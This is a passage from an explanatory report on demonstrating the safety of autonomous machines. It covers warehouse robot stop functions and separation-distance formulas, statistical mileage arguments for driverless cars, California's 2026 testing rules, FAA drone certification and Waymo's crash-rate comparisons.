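The required level depends on three yes-or-no judgments, which Certifico reproduces as a branching diagram: whether the injury would be serious, meaning normally irreversible; whether people are exposed often or for long; and whether they could avoid the harm. For a heavy robot in a busy aisle, the first two answers are yes. The stop function then needs level d if people can usually step aside, or level e, which permits one-tenth the failure rate, if they hardly ever can.

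Engineers calculate the failure rate, much as they do for airliners, because testing one robot for a million hours would take 114 years. According to DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a guide from Germany's accident insurers, the performance level depends on the circuit's structure (such as whether a second channel backs up the first), the reliability of its components, the share of faults that self-checks catch, the quality of the software and the precautions against one cause disabling both channels.

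Earlier editions of ISO 10218 often required performance level d for every safety function. The 2025 edition sets the level for each function separately, according to a sensor-company engineer interviewed in SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* (2025). This lets designers focus on the riskiest functions, but it also makes the outcome depend more on the quality of the risk assessment.

Small failure rates add up across a fleet. If a company runs 1,000 robots for 6,000 hours a year each, or 6 million hours in total, it should expect between 0.6 and 6 dangerous failures of the stop function a year at level d. Most would injure no one, because an injury also requires a person to be in the robot's way before the fault is noticed.

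The rate covers only faults in the safety system. A fault-free scanner that sweeps a flat plane near the floor can still miss the raised forks of a parked forklift, or a person leaning into the aisle from a ladder. Such misses are a problem with the safety of the intended function, and a higher performance level would not fix them.

### How far away the robot must start to stop

A reliable stop is useful only if it starts early enough. ISO 13855 gives the method for calculating the distance, and its third edition came out in November 2024. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) lists among the main changes a "dynamic separation distance" for mobile applications, where the machine moves toward the person as well. Using simplified symbols, the formula that Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives for this case is

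S = (K × T) + M + D + Z.

S is the distance at which the robot must detect the person, K is the person's speed, and T is the time the robot needs to react and stop. M is how far the robot travels in that time. D allows for a person reaching past the sensor's detection zone, and Z allows for factors such as measurement error and worn brakes.

Suppose a person walks toward a robot at 1.6 m/s, the speed the standard uses for walking. The robot is driving at its top speed of 1.5 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react, and then brakes at a constant rate to a stop in 0.5 seconds.

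- The robot needs 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 seconds in all.
- The person covers 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 m.
- The robot covers 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 m before it starts to brake.
- While braking, it averages half its speed and covers 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 m.

The total is 1.12 + 0.30 + 0.375 = 1.795 m, or about 1.8 m before the margins D and Z.

The standard's formula for the robot's travel is different but gives the same result. It multiplies the starting speed by the full 0.7 seconds, giving 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 m, then subtracts the distance that braking saves. Stopping from 1.5 m/s in 0.5 seconds means a deceleration of 3 m/s², so braking saves ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 0.375 m, which leaves 0.675 m. Another term covers a robot that is still speeding up when it detects the person, but it is zero here because the robot is already at top speed.

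The distance depends heavily on these assumptions. At 3 m/s with the same brakes, the robot would take one second to stop and the distance would grow to about 4 m. A worker running at 3 m/s toward the slower robot would need about 2.8 m, but the standard assumes a walking speed and doesn't allow for running. A heavier load or a dusty floor also lengthens braking. Designers who measure the stopping time must use the longest of ten measurements.

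### When contact is allowed

A robot arm that packs boxes next to a worker can't stay 1.8 m away. OSHA describes two alternatives. In hand guiding, the arm moves only while the worker steers it and holds down a control. In power and force limiting, the arm may touch the worker, but not hard enough to injure them.

The contact limits depend on the body part and on whether the person can move away. IBF Solutions distinguishes a hand that the robot clamps against something from an upper arm that it only pushes. The 2016 specification that ISO 10218 has since absorbed allowed a force of 140 newtons on a clamped hand, about the weight of 14 kilograms, and twice that on a hand free to move. It also limited pressure, because the same force does more damage through a sharp corner than through a padded surface. Robots are supposed to avoid any contact with the face, temples and throat.

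The pressure limits came largely from a study at the University of Mainz in Germany, in which researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. OSHA therefore describes the limits as intended to avoid pain, which leaves some margin before injury. The study does not show that the same contact would be harmless for a child or a frail person, but this is less of a problem in a warehouse, where only working adults are allowed, than it would be in a home.

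The integrator measures force and pressure for each contact it expects and compares them with the limits. If the arm later carries a heavier or sharper object, those measurements no longer apply. In the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the annex on separation distance is mandatory, but the annex on contact limits is "informative", meaning it is not mandatory.

### Keeping the stop function apart from the planning software

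If a fault in the route planner sends a robot at full speed into an occupied aisle, a safety scanner detects something inside the protective distance and signals a safety controller, which brakes the robot. The planner cannot override this. The scanner does not need to recognize a person, because anything within that distance triggers a stop.

Such modest evidence can be convincing because the stop function is separate from the route planner. The planner can face far too many situations to test. The stop function only has to detect whether something is in the scanner's field and, if so, stop the robot within a known distance at a known speed and load. Engineers can test the worst combinations of these conditions and calculate the failure rate of the parts. They can then replace the planner every week without repeating this work, as long as the new version doesn't change the robot's maximum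 speed, its load, its brakes or what the scanner can detect.

This approach works only if the safety functions are really separate from the ordinary ones. TÜV Rheinland (2021), a test laboratory, points out that one control system may handle both, and that some safety functions also affect ordinary ones. Many machines also use muting, which switches off a sensor for part of the work cycle, for example to let a robot drive up to a shelf. If ordinary software decides when to mute the sensor, a planning error can disable the protection, however low the sensor's failure rate.

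Sharif (2026), in *Rethinking robotic safety*, argues that robots run by AI models need this separation even more, because their behavior varies and the safety system must act predictably when their perception fails. He also wants protective zones that grow and shrink in real time as robots and people move. Sharif's company, 3Laws, works on robot safety and stands to benefit from the idea, but fixed zones do cause many needless stops. However, a safety system that tracks people and predicts where they will go is more complicated, and much of the case for the stop function depends on its simplicity.

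### Harm that a stop does not prevent

All of this depends on a stationary robot being safe, which is sometimes not the case. A robot that stops correctly can still block a fire exit, and a fault that stops a whole fleet may block several aisles at once. The site's risk assessment can identify the problem and the integrator can keep routes away from exits, but people's safety then depends on the planning software, which does not have to meet a required failure rate.

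Dropped loads are another gap. ISO 13855 does not cover "gravity falls", mechanical breakage or ejected material, according to ISO (2024), so the 1.8 m distance worked out above does not protect against a box sliding off the top of a shelf. Hard braking can cause such a fall. ISO 3691-4 sets requirements for stability and load handling, but a truck that passes a stability test can still carry a badly packed shelf.

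Robots can also damage one another. In July 2021, three robots collided on the storage grid of an Ocado grocery warehouse in southeast London and started a fire, which a system for detecting people would not have prevented.

The hardest case is a robot that follows its program correctly when the programmed action is wrong. It might deliver a leaking drum of acid to a packing station while all its sensors and brakes are working. OSHA describes a broadly similar accident, in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Cleaning it triggered the signal to resume, and the robot continued along its programmed path and struck the worker. OSHA suggests the causes were insufficient safeguarding and servicing the robot without locking out the power, neither of which is a component failure.

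The maker of a robot with one job can list many such errors in advance and design against them. But ISO considers it "not possible" to list all significant hazards for the range of applications ISO 10218 covers. It leaves the others to the risk assessment for each application, which starts from a defined task.

### What injury records show

Standards describe how a robot should protect people, but only injury records can show how often people get hurt. These records are sparse for warehouse robots, and the best US count of deaths covers robots of all kinds. Larry Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched federal records by keyword and found 41 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2017. About four in five involved stationary robots. However, mobile robots were rare for most of those years, and the figures can't show which type is safer without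 the number of hours people worked near each.

Swedish and Japanese studies cited by OSHA found that many robot accidents happen during installation, programming and maintenance rather than normal operation. In one case in the manual, a worker entered a running robot's space and was pinned against a post. Possible causes include fencing that let someone in without stopping the robot. Protective distances do little to protect a technician who has to work within reach of the arm, so the lockout rules are especially important.

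Evidence from warehouses is mostly about overall injury rates. In 2020 the investigative newsroom Reveal obtained internal Amazon records and reported that serious injuries, meaning those that led to time off or restricted duties, were about 50% more common in the company's robotic warehouses than in its other warehouses from 2016 to 2019. Workers told Reveal that because of the robots, they were expected to handle several times as many items per hour. Amazon disputed Reveal's interpretation.

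*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, a later study of Amazon by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, had more mixed results. Robots were associated with roughly 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more of the less severe ones, plausibly because robots take over some of the walking and heavy work and leave people with faster, more repetitive tasks. The two analyses define severity differently and cover only Amazon. Neither could assign robots to warehouses at random, so differences in size, products or management may explain part of the gap in injuries between warehouses with and without robots.

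Much of the harm in both results probably comes from lifting, reaching and twisting at the pace the system sets, and neither result is a count of people hit by robots. A robot can contribute to these strain injuries without touching anyone, so lowering the failure rate of its stop function would not prevent them.

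## Miles and flight hours completed before approval

Engineers can calculate how often a warehouse robot's stop circuit will fail because they know how often its parts fail, but nobody has such figures for software that decides when to turn left across traffic. An alternative is to run the whole machine for a long time and count what goes wrong. California requires this of companies that want to put driverless cars on its roads, and the FAA has required it of drone makers.

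### The rule of three

Suppose a machine causes some event, such as a fatal crash, at a constant average rate of λ per mile. The chance that it covers *n* miles without one is

e^(−λ*n*).

The higher the rate, the less likely a long clean record becomes. Statisticians commonly rule out any rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression to 0.05 and solving for λ gives the highest rate they cannot rule out:

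λ = −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 miles without a crash, the 95% upper limit is therefore one crash per 1,000 miles, and the true rate could be anywhere from zero to that limit. The rule also works for flight hours and patients. For the 33 throat surgery patients in the da Vinci SP study, it gives 3/33, or 9.1%, close to the exact figure of 8.7%. If one event occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

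The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant, that nobody changes the system, and that the test driving resembles the driving the machine will do later. All three assumptions are doubtful for cars. A system that performs well all summer may do badly in the first snow. Developers also release new software every few weeks. Strictly speaking, each release restarts the count, but developers carry the old miles forward, assuming the new version is no worse. Incident-free miles on easy roads, like those of the airport shuttle, are poor evidence of safety on harder ones.

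### How many miles it takes to match human drivers

In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this arithmetic to American roads. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

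without a single death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years. The result is not very sensitive to the year chosen. With the 2023 rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance would be about 238 million miles.

A fleet as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires driving 275 million miles without a death. A fleet twice as safe has a 22% chance. If one person dies, the fleet must drive about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

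It takes far more driving to show that a system is somewhat better than people. If λ₀ is the human death rate and λ the fleet's true rate, the distance needed is

*n* = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ)]².

In the formula, 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.842 to an 80% chance that the test will detect a real improvement. For a fleet with 20% fewer deaths per mile, λ is 0.872 per 100 million miles and the required distance is about 11 billion miles. The difference between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so small improvements take far more miles to demonstrate. For a 5% improvement, Kalra and Paddock calculate 215 billion miles, which would take their test fleet nearly 10,000 years to drive.

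They repeated the calculations for injuries and crashes, which are much more common:

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if it matches that of human drivers | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
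| A rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

These figures are closer to minimums than to best estimates. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known and fixed, although many crashes go unreported and the US death rate had fallen by more than a third since 1994. They also compared the fleet with all drivers, including drunk ones. If careful drivers cause half as many deaths per mile as the average driver, a regulator who wants software to match them would need 550 million miles without a death rather than 275 million.

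Soon after the RAND report came out, Peter Bishop, a safety engineer, proposed on a mailing list that regulators could count crashes instead of deaths. His post, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (Bishop, 2016), pointed out that driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep many crashes from becoming fatal. He estimated from RAND's graph that a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each. Martyn Thomas (2016) replied in the same thread that the driverless cars would have to encounter the same range of driving conditions as human-driven cars, and as often.

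Bishop's proposal makes the test practical, but it assumes that crashes are about as likely to be fatal with software driving as with people driving, which may not be true. Software that never gets distracted might avoid most minor rear-end collisions but, in rare cases, fail to brake for a pedestrian at full speed. Its death rate would then be higher than an estimate based on its crash count.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show before release that a car will cause few enough deaths and injuries. They called for pilot studies, other kinds of tests, and rules designed to change as evidence comes in. Commercial fleets have since driven distances that a test fleet could not have covered. Waymo's driverless cars passed 100 million miles in 2025, but they drove most of those miles after regulators had let the company carry the public.

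### Earlier results on software, and the use of prior evidence

Aviation researchers had faced the same problem more than twenty years earlier. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined whether anyone could measure the reliability of flight control software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. As with the similar target for airliners, testing would take far too long, because ten thousand copies running side by side would need over a century to produce one failure on average. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing cannot measure reliability at this level.

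They also rejected a popular workaround, having separate teams write several versions of a program and choosing the output by majority vote. As with duplicated control channels, the reliability calculation holds only if the versions fail independently, and confirming that would take about as much testing as engineers had hoped to avoid.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached a similar conclusion that year with Bayesian statistics, a method that starts from an opinion about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. Take an assessor who begins with no opinion and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, this assessor should put the chance that the system survives another *t* hours at

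*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A program that has run for a given time without failing has an even chance of failing in the next period of the same length. After 1,000 hours without a failure, for example, it has an even chance of failing in the next 1,000. Anyone who wants to be confident that a program will run for a billion hours without failing needs either a failure-free record of roughly that length or strong evidence from a source other than testing.

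Cars are a less extreme case than airliners. At 25 miles per hour, the 2013 death rate is one death in about 3.7 million hours of driving. A test fleet can't drive enough hours to measure a rate that low, but a large commercial fleet eventually can.

The Bayesian approach can also combine miles with other evidence. Suppose that, after design reviews and simulation, a company's engineers see a 90% chance that their system causes one death per billion miles and a 10% chance that it causes two per 100 million, nearly twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance of the higher rate falls from 10% to 1.6%. A skeptic who started at 50% would still see a 13% chance. After only 50,000 miles without a death, neither estimate would have changed noticeably.

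The outcome depends on the starting opinion, and a company has an incentive to choose an optimistic one. Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and several colleagues tried to limit this problem in work on driverless cars published in 2019 and 2020. Their method asks the assessor only for a partial statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the rate is below this figure". Of all the starting opinions that fit the statement, it then uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. This prevents the assessor from adding unstated optimistic assumptions, but someone still has to justify the 90%. A regulator that accepts far fewer than 275 million miles is relying on a similar justification, even if it never does the calculation.

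### California's mileage thresholds

California requires companies to complete a minimum number of test miles before they apply to deploy autonomous vehicles commercially. Under rules the state adopted on April 28, 2026, a company tests first with a safety driver and then without one. Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A heavy truck therefore needs a million test miles before deployment, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. The rules also ended the state's ban on autonomous vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more.

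| Vehicle | Minimum with a safety driver | Minimum without a driver | Miles driven outside California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 50,000 | 50,000 | Do not count toward the minimum |
| Low-speed vehicle, such as a campus shuttle | 10,000 | 10,000 | Do not count toward the minimum |
| Heavy truck | 500,000 | 500,000 | Up to 400,000 count in each phase |

A company that later wants to expand its operational design domain (ODD) has to drive additional test miles.

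The department based these numbers mostly on precedent. According to California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the figure for cars comes from the test data of companies that had already received driverless testing permits. The figure for low-speed vehicles is lower because they run on more limited routes. For trucks, the department considered the mileage of fleets in other states, along with their longer routes and higher speeds. The department's stated reasons don't include a calculation of the miles needed to demonstrate an acceptable crash rate.

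Carmakers must drive all of their minimum miles in California because the department considers places such as San Francisco unusually complex. They may submit results from elsewhere as additional evidence. Truck makers may drive some of their minimum miles in other states because many already test on highways there, but they must drive at least 100,000 miles in California, whose freeways the department also regards as distinctive.

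Truck miles driven outside California count only if the conditions were the same as, or comparable to, those in which the company intends to operate. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* defines "comparable" as similar in road type, speed and lane limits, climate, and signs and markings. The company must supply the same records of crashes, system failures and hard braking as it would for California miles. There is no time limit, so miles from before the rules took effect can count. A truck may have had many software releases since it drove those miles, which makes it harder to defend the assumption that the system is unchanged.

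RAND's hypothetical test fleet would cover 50,000 miles in 20 hours. Driving that distance without a crash would rule out only systems that crash more than about 30 times as often as human drivers. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the crash rate would be 3/50,000, or about one crash every 17,000 miles, whereas RAND's figures give human drivers about one reported crash every 526,000 miles. A system that crashed ten times as often as people would still have a 39% chance of completing the 50,000 miles without a crash.

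Even this overstates the evidence from testing with a safety driver, because the driver is there to prevent crashes that the software would otherwise cause. The rules also don't require a record free of collisions. A company has to report its collisions, and the department decides how much they matter.

The threshold makes more sense as a test of maturity. A system that breaks down every 1,000 miles will do so about 50 times in 50,000 miles, enough to estimate the rate to within about 30% and to study the causes. A company that has driven this far has also had to train its staff, maintain vehicles and deal with the police. The California DMV says that the minimum shows "sufficient experience to apply", and that it will judge each application as a whole, including the company's safety case, rather than rely on the minimum alone.

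The trucking company Knight-Swift told the California DMV that 500,000 miles was too few to compare the safety of driverless trucks with that of trucks with drivers, and asked for more. The DMV replied that the figure was sufficient as a minimum, given the mileage of fleets in other states and the way trucks operate. It explained how it chose the figure but did not answer the objection. Half a million crash-free miles would rule out only crash rates above about one in 167,000 miles. But raising the threshold to five million miles would still not have produced a usable comparison of fatal crashes, and it would have kept smaller companies out for longer. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reported that Kodiak Robotics, which develops autonomous trucks, welcomed the rules for giving companies clarity while keeping oversight.

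### Why California dropped disengagement reports

For years the best-known figures from California's testing program came from companies' annual disengagement reports. A disengagement happens when the automated driving system (ADS) stops driving and the human takes over. Journalists and investors ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

The ratio was a poor measure of safety. A cautious test driver who takes over at the slightest doubt makes the software look worse, and a company can improve its score by testing on easy roads or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. Some disengagements are unrelated to danger, such as when a driver takes over at the end of a shift.

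The department's draft of April 2025 nevertheless kept the reports and would have made companies file them more often. The industry objected as a body, and the revised draft of December 2025 replaced them with reports of particular incidents, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. The California DMV explained that it no longer considered disengagements the most meaningful measure of how safely a system performs, because many happen for routine or precautionary reasons. Companies now report the following instead:

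- system failures during tests with a safety driver, meaning cases in which the driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation keeps the ADS from driving reliably
- immobilizations of driverless vehicles, meaning stops in a traffic lane that end only when a person drives the vehicle or retrieves it
- hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, if the vehicle slows by 3 meters per second or more and brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second
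- miles driven and collisions

The new measures are harder to manipulate by changing how nervous the test drivers are, because sensors can record hard braking and anyone can see a stranded car. However, the system failure category may not cover a car's misjudgments. Suppose a car fails to yield to a cyclist while all its hardware and software work as designed, and the test driver steps in. The company would have reported a disengagement under the old rule. Now reporting depends on whether the company classifies the misjudgment as a malfunction or degradation, even though safety drivers are there largely to catch such misjudgments. The department can still ask for details, but only about incidents it learns of.

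### Flight hours for the Matternet M2

The FAA has used a similar method for small drones, with much stricter conditions on which flight hours count. Its durability and reliability testing requires the manufacturer to fly the drone as customers will fly it, for a set number of hours, without a serious failure. The agency developed the method because its design standards for crewed aircraft, which cover features such as cockpits and seats, are poorly suited to small drones.

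Matternet's M2 became the first delivery drone to receive a type certificate this way in September 2022, about four years after the company applied. The M2 is a battery-powered drone with four rotors. It weighs about 29 pounds fully loaded and carries medical samples and supplies, for instance between hospital buildings. The FAA wrote airworthiness criteria specifically for the M2 and published them for comment before making them final.

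During the test flights, no failure may lead to any of these outcomes:

- loss of control
- loss of flight, which means that the drone cannot complete its flight as planned
- departure from the area in which the drone is supposed to stay
- an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area

A parachute landing outside the recovery area still counts as a loss of flight. A minor fault does not end the test if the drone then lands where it should.

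The flights must cover the full range of distances, weights, temperatures, winds and battery states that the manufacturer wants the certificate to allow, including the worst combinations. They must also reflect the mix of routes in the planned service. The flights must not require exceptional piloting skill, and mechanics may do only the maintenance that the manual prescribes. Once an aircraft begins the tests, the manufacturer must report every flight it makes, including those with unfavorable results.

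Some failures might not happen by chance during those hours, so engineers deliberately cause probable failures in separate tests, such as the loss of the radio link or the satellite navigation signal. The drone must stay under control and inside its area. It must also fly safely at 5% above its maximum weight.

The published criteria for the M2 don't state how many hours it had to fly. The FAA sets the number for each project and asks for more hours when the drone will fly over more densely populated areas. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a falling drone endangers anyone within 10 square meters, and the authority will accept one person struck per 100,000 flight hours.

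- Over countryside with 10 people per square kilometer, about one crash in 10,000 would hit someone. A crash every 10 hours would be tolerable, and 30 clean hours would demonstrate it.
- Over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometer, about one crash in 100 would hit someone. The drone may then crash only once in 1,000 hours, which takes 3,000 clean hours to demonstrate.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores that most people are indoors much of the time. But the flight hours a manufacturer needs still rise in proportion to the number of people below, so a hundred times as many people would require a hundred times as many hours.

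If a drone fails the tests, the manufacturer can redesign it and try again, which raises the chance of passing by luck. A drone whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If its maker could restart ten times without fixing anything, the chance of passing at least once would be about 40%. The FAA can use the complete flight reports to check whether each new attempt followed a real repair.

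### Why the hours are stronger evidence than the miles

Ten drones flying five hours a day could complete the 3,000 hours in the suburban example within two months. The 275 million miles in the RAND calculation amount to 11 million hours at 25 miles per hour. Drones need fewer hours mainly because most of their crashes hurt nobody, which lets their designers tolerate a crash rate high enough to measure. A car drives within a few feet of other people nearly all the time, so its designers have to make serious errors extremely rare.

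The FAA also counts any crash or failure to finish the flight properly, even if no one is hurt. Counting car crashes instead of deaths relies on an uncertain link between the two. For drones, the chance that a falling aircraft kills someone depends mostly on how many people are below and how well they are sheltered, which the FAA can estimate without knowing anything about the software.

The test conditions also differ. Matternet had to fly the design it wanted certified, in the worst conditions it wanted the certificate to allow. California's rules require miles throughout the intended ODD, but not under its worst combinations of conditions, and a company may change its software during testing. A delivery drone also has a simpler task than a robotaxi. It flies the same few routes above nearly all obstacles, so a few thousand hours can include most of what it will encounter in service, while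 a robotaxi can encounter something new on any street.

But drone flight hours are convincing evidence only about events common enough to occur in that time. A collision with a medical helicopter could kill everyone on board, so it must be far rarer than an ordinary crash. Three thousand hours without such a collision would show only that it happens less than about once in 1,000 hours, which nobody would accept. As with cars, the regulator has to rely on other evidence for that risk, such as limits on where the drone may fly and systems that keep it away from other aircraft.

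## Crash records of fleets in service

By June 2026 the robotaxis of Waymo, an Alphabet company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it kills no more people than human drivers do. Waymo's fleet does not pass that test, because at least two people died in 2025 in crashes involving its cars, although in both cases another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo. Injuries and airbag deployments are much more common than deaths, so the record is now long enough to compare their rates with those of human drivers.

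### Which crashes count

Since 2021 NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system (ADS) was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. The agency wanted the reports mainly to find defects, and early versions of the order covered almost any contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes one report of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. In June 2025 NHTSA added a minimum for property damage, so counts of minor crashes before and after that date are not comparable.

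Human drivers report a much smaller share of their crashes than operators of autonomous vehicles do. About a third of crashes with injuries, and more than half of all crashes, are never reported to the police. Comparing raw counts of reported crashes would therefore make the software look far worse than it is.

Waymo corrects the human figures for unreported crashes. It assumes that the police hear of only 68% of injury crashes, which raises the human rate by nearly half. Through June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the corrected human rate of 3.77. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates of airbag deployments and serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

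Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, adjusted the software's figures instead. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors, judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, or 22%. Such judgments are subjective, but the federal files mention police involvement in 68% of the "yes" crashes and only 16% of the "no" crashes.

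It is also easy to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, and in 2022 the United States had 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure makes the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

### Matching the roads

Neither Waymo nor IIHS includes freeways in its comparison. Waymo also weights the human crash rate toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. These comparisons don't match driving by hour of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. This may bias the comparison against Waymo, since driving late at night is riskier and 41% of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones.

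The size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends heavily on which streets the human benchmark covers. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanized area and got 1.27, which a correction for unreported crashes would raise only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because Waymo's benchmark covers dense city streets rather than the whole region, although the years differ too. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is lower than both benchmarks, by 90% for the first and about 64% for the corrected second.

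### From counts to a rate ratio

In the IIHS comparison, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that someone would or might have reported to the police, in about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 900,509 police-reported crash involvements in about 222 billion miles.

- Waymo's rate is 64 / 50 = 1.28 per million miles.
- The human rate is 900,509 / 222,000 = 4.06 per million miles.
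- The ratio is 1.28 / 4.06 ≈ 0.315, or 68% fewer crashes for Waymo.

Nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from the 64. Statisticians usually calculate the interval on the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of

√(1/64 + 1/900,509) ≈ 0.125.

The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.315 × e^(−1.96 × 0.125) to 0.315 × e^(1.96 × 0.125), or from 0.25 to 0.40. Even at the upper end, Waymo had 60% fewer crashes. But the interval accounts only for chance, not for mistakes in reading the crash descriptions or a badly chosen benchmark.

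Results for single cities can be much less reliable. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on two crashes.

### Results for injuries, and the gap on deaths

Waymo's own researchers have published the longest series of comparisons. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues reported in *Traffic Injury Prevention* on eleven types of crash over 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was 96%, for injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since extended the analysis on its website.

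An earlier study by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re used liability claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. Ordinary drivers would have had about 78 and 26, so the reductions were about 88% and 92%. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the reductions were only slightly smaller, at 86% and 90%, when Swiss Re compared Waymo with drivers of recent car models, which have better safety equipment.

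| Study | Driverless miles | Human data | Reduction for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Police reports, corrected for underreporting | 80% in injury crashes, 55% in police-reported crashes |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Insurance claims | 92% in injury claims, 88% in property damage claims |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Police reports, uncorrected | 81% in injury crashes, 68% in police-reportable crashes |
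| Waymo, through June 2026 | 271.3 million | Police reports, weighted by location | 82% in injury crashes, 82% in airbag crashes, 95% in crashes with serious injury or death |

The four studies overlap, so their results are not independent. The reductions also vary by type of crash. Waymo reports 88 rear-end injury crashes against 169 expected, a reduction of only 48%. In the IIHS data, Waymo cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often, but the uncertainty interval for that figure includes no difference.

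Driverless crashes injure people less often partly because some of the cars are empty. In 31 of the 64 crashes that IIHS counted, nobody was in the Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated that empty vehicles explain about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes in how often someone is hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. This is a good argument against the idea that empty cars explain most of the benefit.

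Waymo says it has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths, and it does not report them separately. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, they would have had about six in the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would record two or fewer about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths, but Waymo's published rates imply only about three such crashes, against 58 expected. That is strong evidence of fewer severe crashes overall, but it does not establish whether the few that remain are unusually likely to kill someone.

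### Objections to the comparison

Waymo or its partners wrote most of these studies. Waymo gives the federal report number of each crash it counts, so outsiders can check which crashes it included. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar result by a different method, but its analysis, like Waymo's, relies on Waymo for the number of miles driven.

Critics also say that the average driver is too low a benchmark because the average includes drunk drivers. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a fleet "safe". In other research, Waymo compares its software with an attentive, unimpaired driver, but it says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. As a rough adjustment, if careful drivers had half the average injury crash rate, Waymo's rate would still be 64% below theirs.

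When a Waymo car's software can't confidently interpret a scene, it can request help from a remote agent. Waymo says the software remains in charge of the driving and that remote assistance was always part of the design. The crash rate therefore reflects the performance of both the cars and the staff who advise them, and it might not stay the same if the company cut that staff or doubled the number of cars each agent serves.

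Software changes are harder to account for, because Waymo pools the miles of every release. Waymo says that separating them would leave too few crashes to analyze. More than four-fifths of the miles date from after 2024, so the record mostly describes fairly recent software. Waymo relies on its safety case to decide whether a new release is ready, and describes the crash record as validation after the fact.

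Shared software also makes the interval above less reliable, because the calculation assumes that crashes are independent, like the mistakes of separate drivers. A flaw in one release reaches the whole fleet, and unusual conditions can trigger it in many cars on the same evening.

### Fleets without a usable rate

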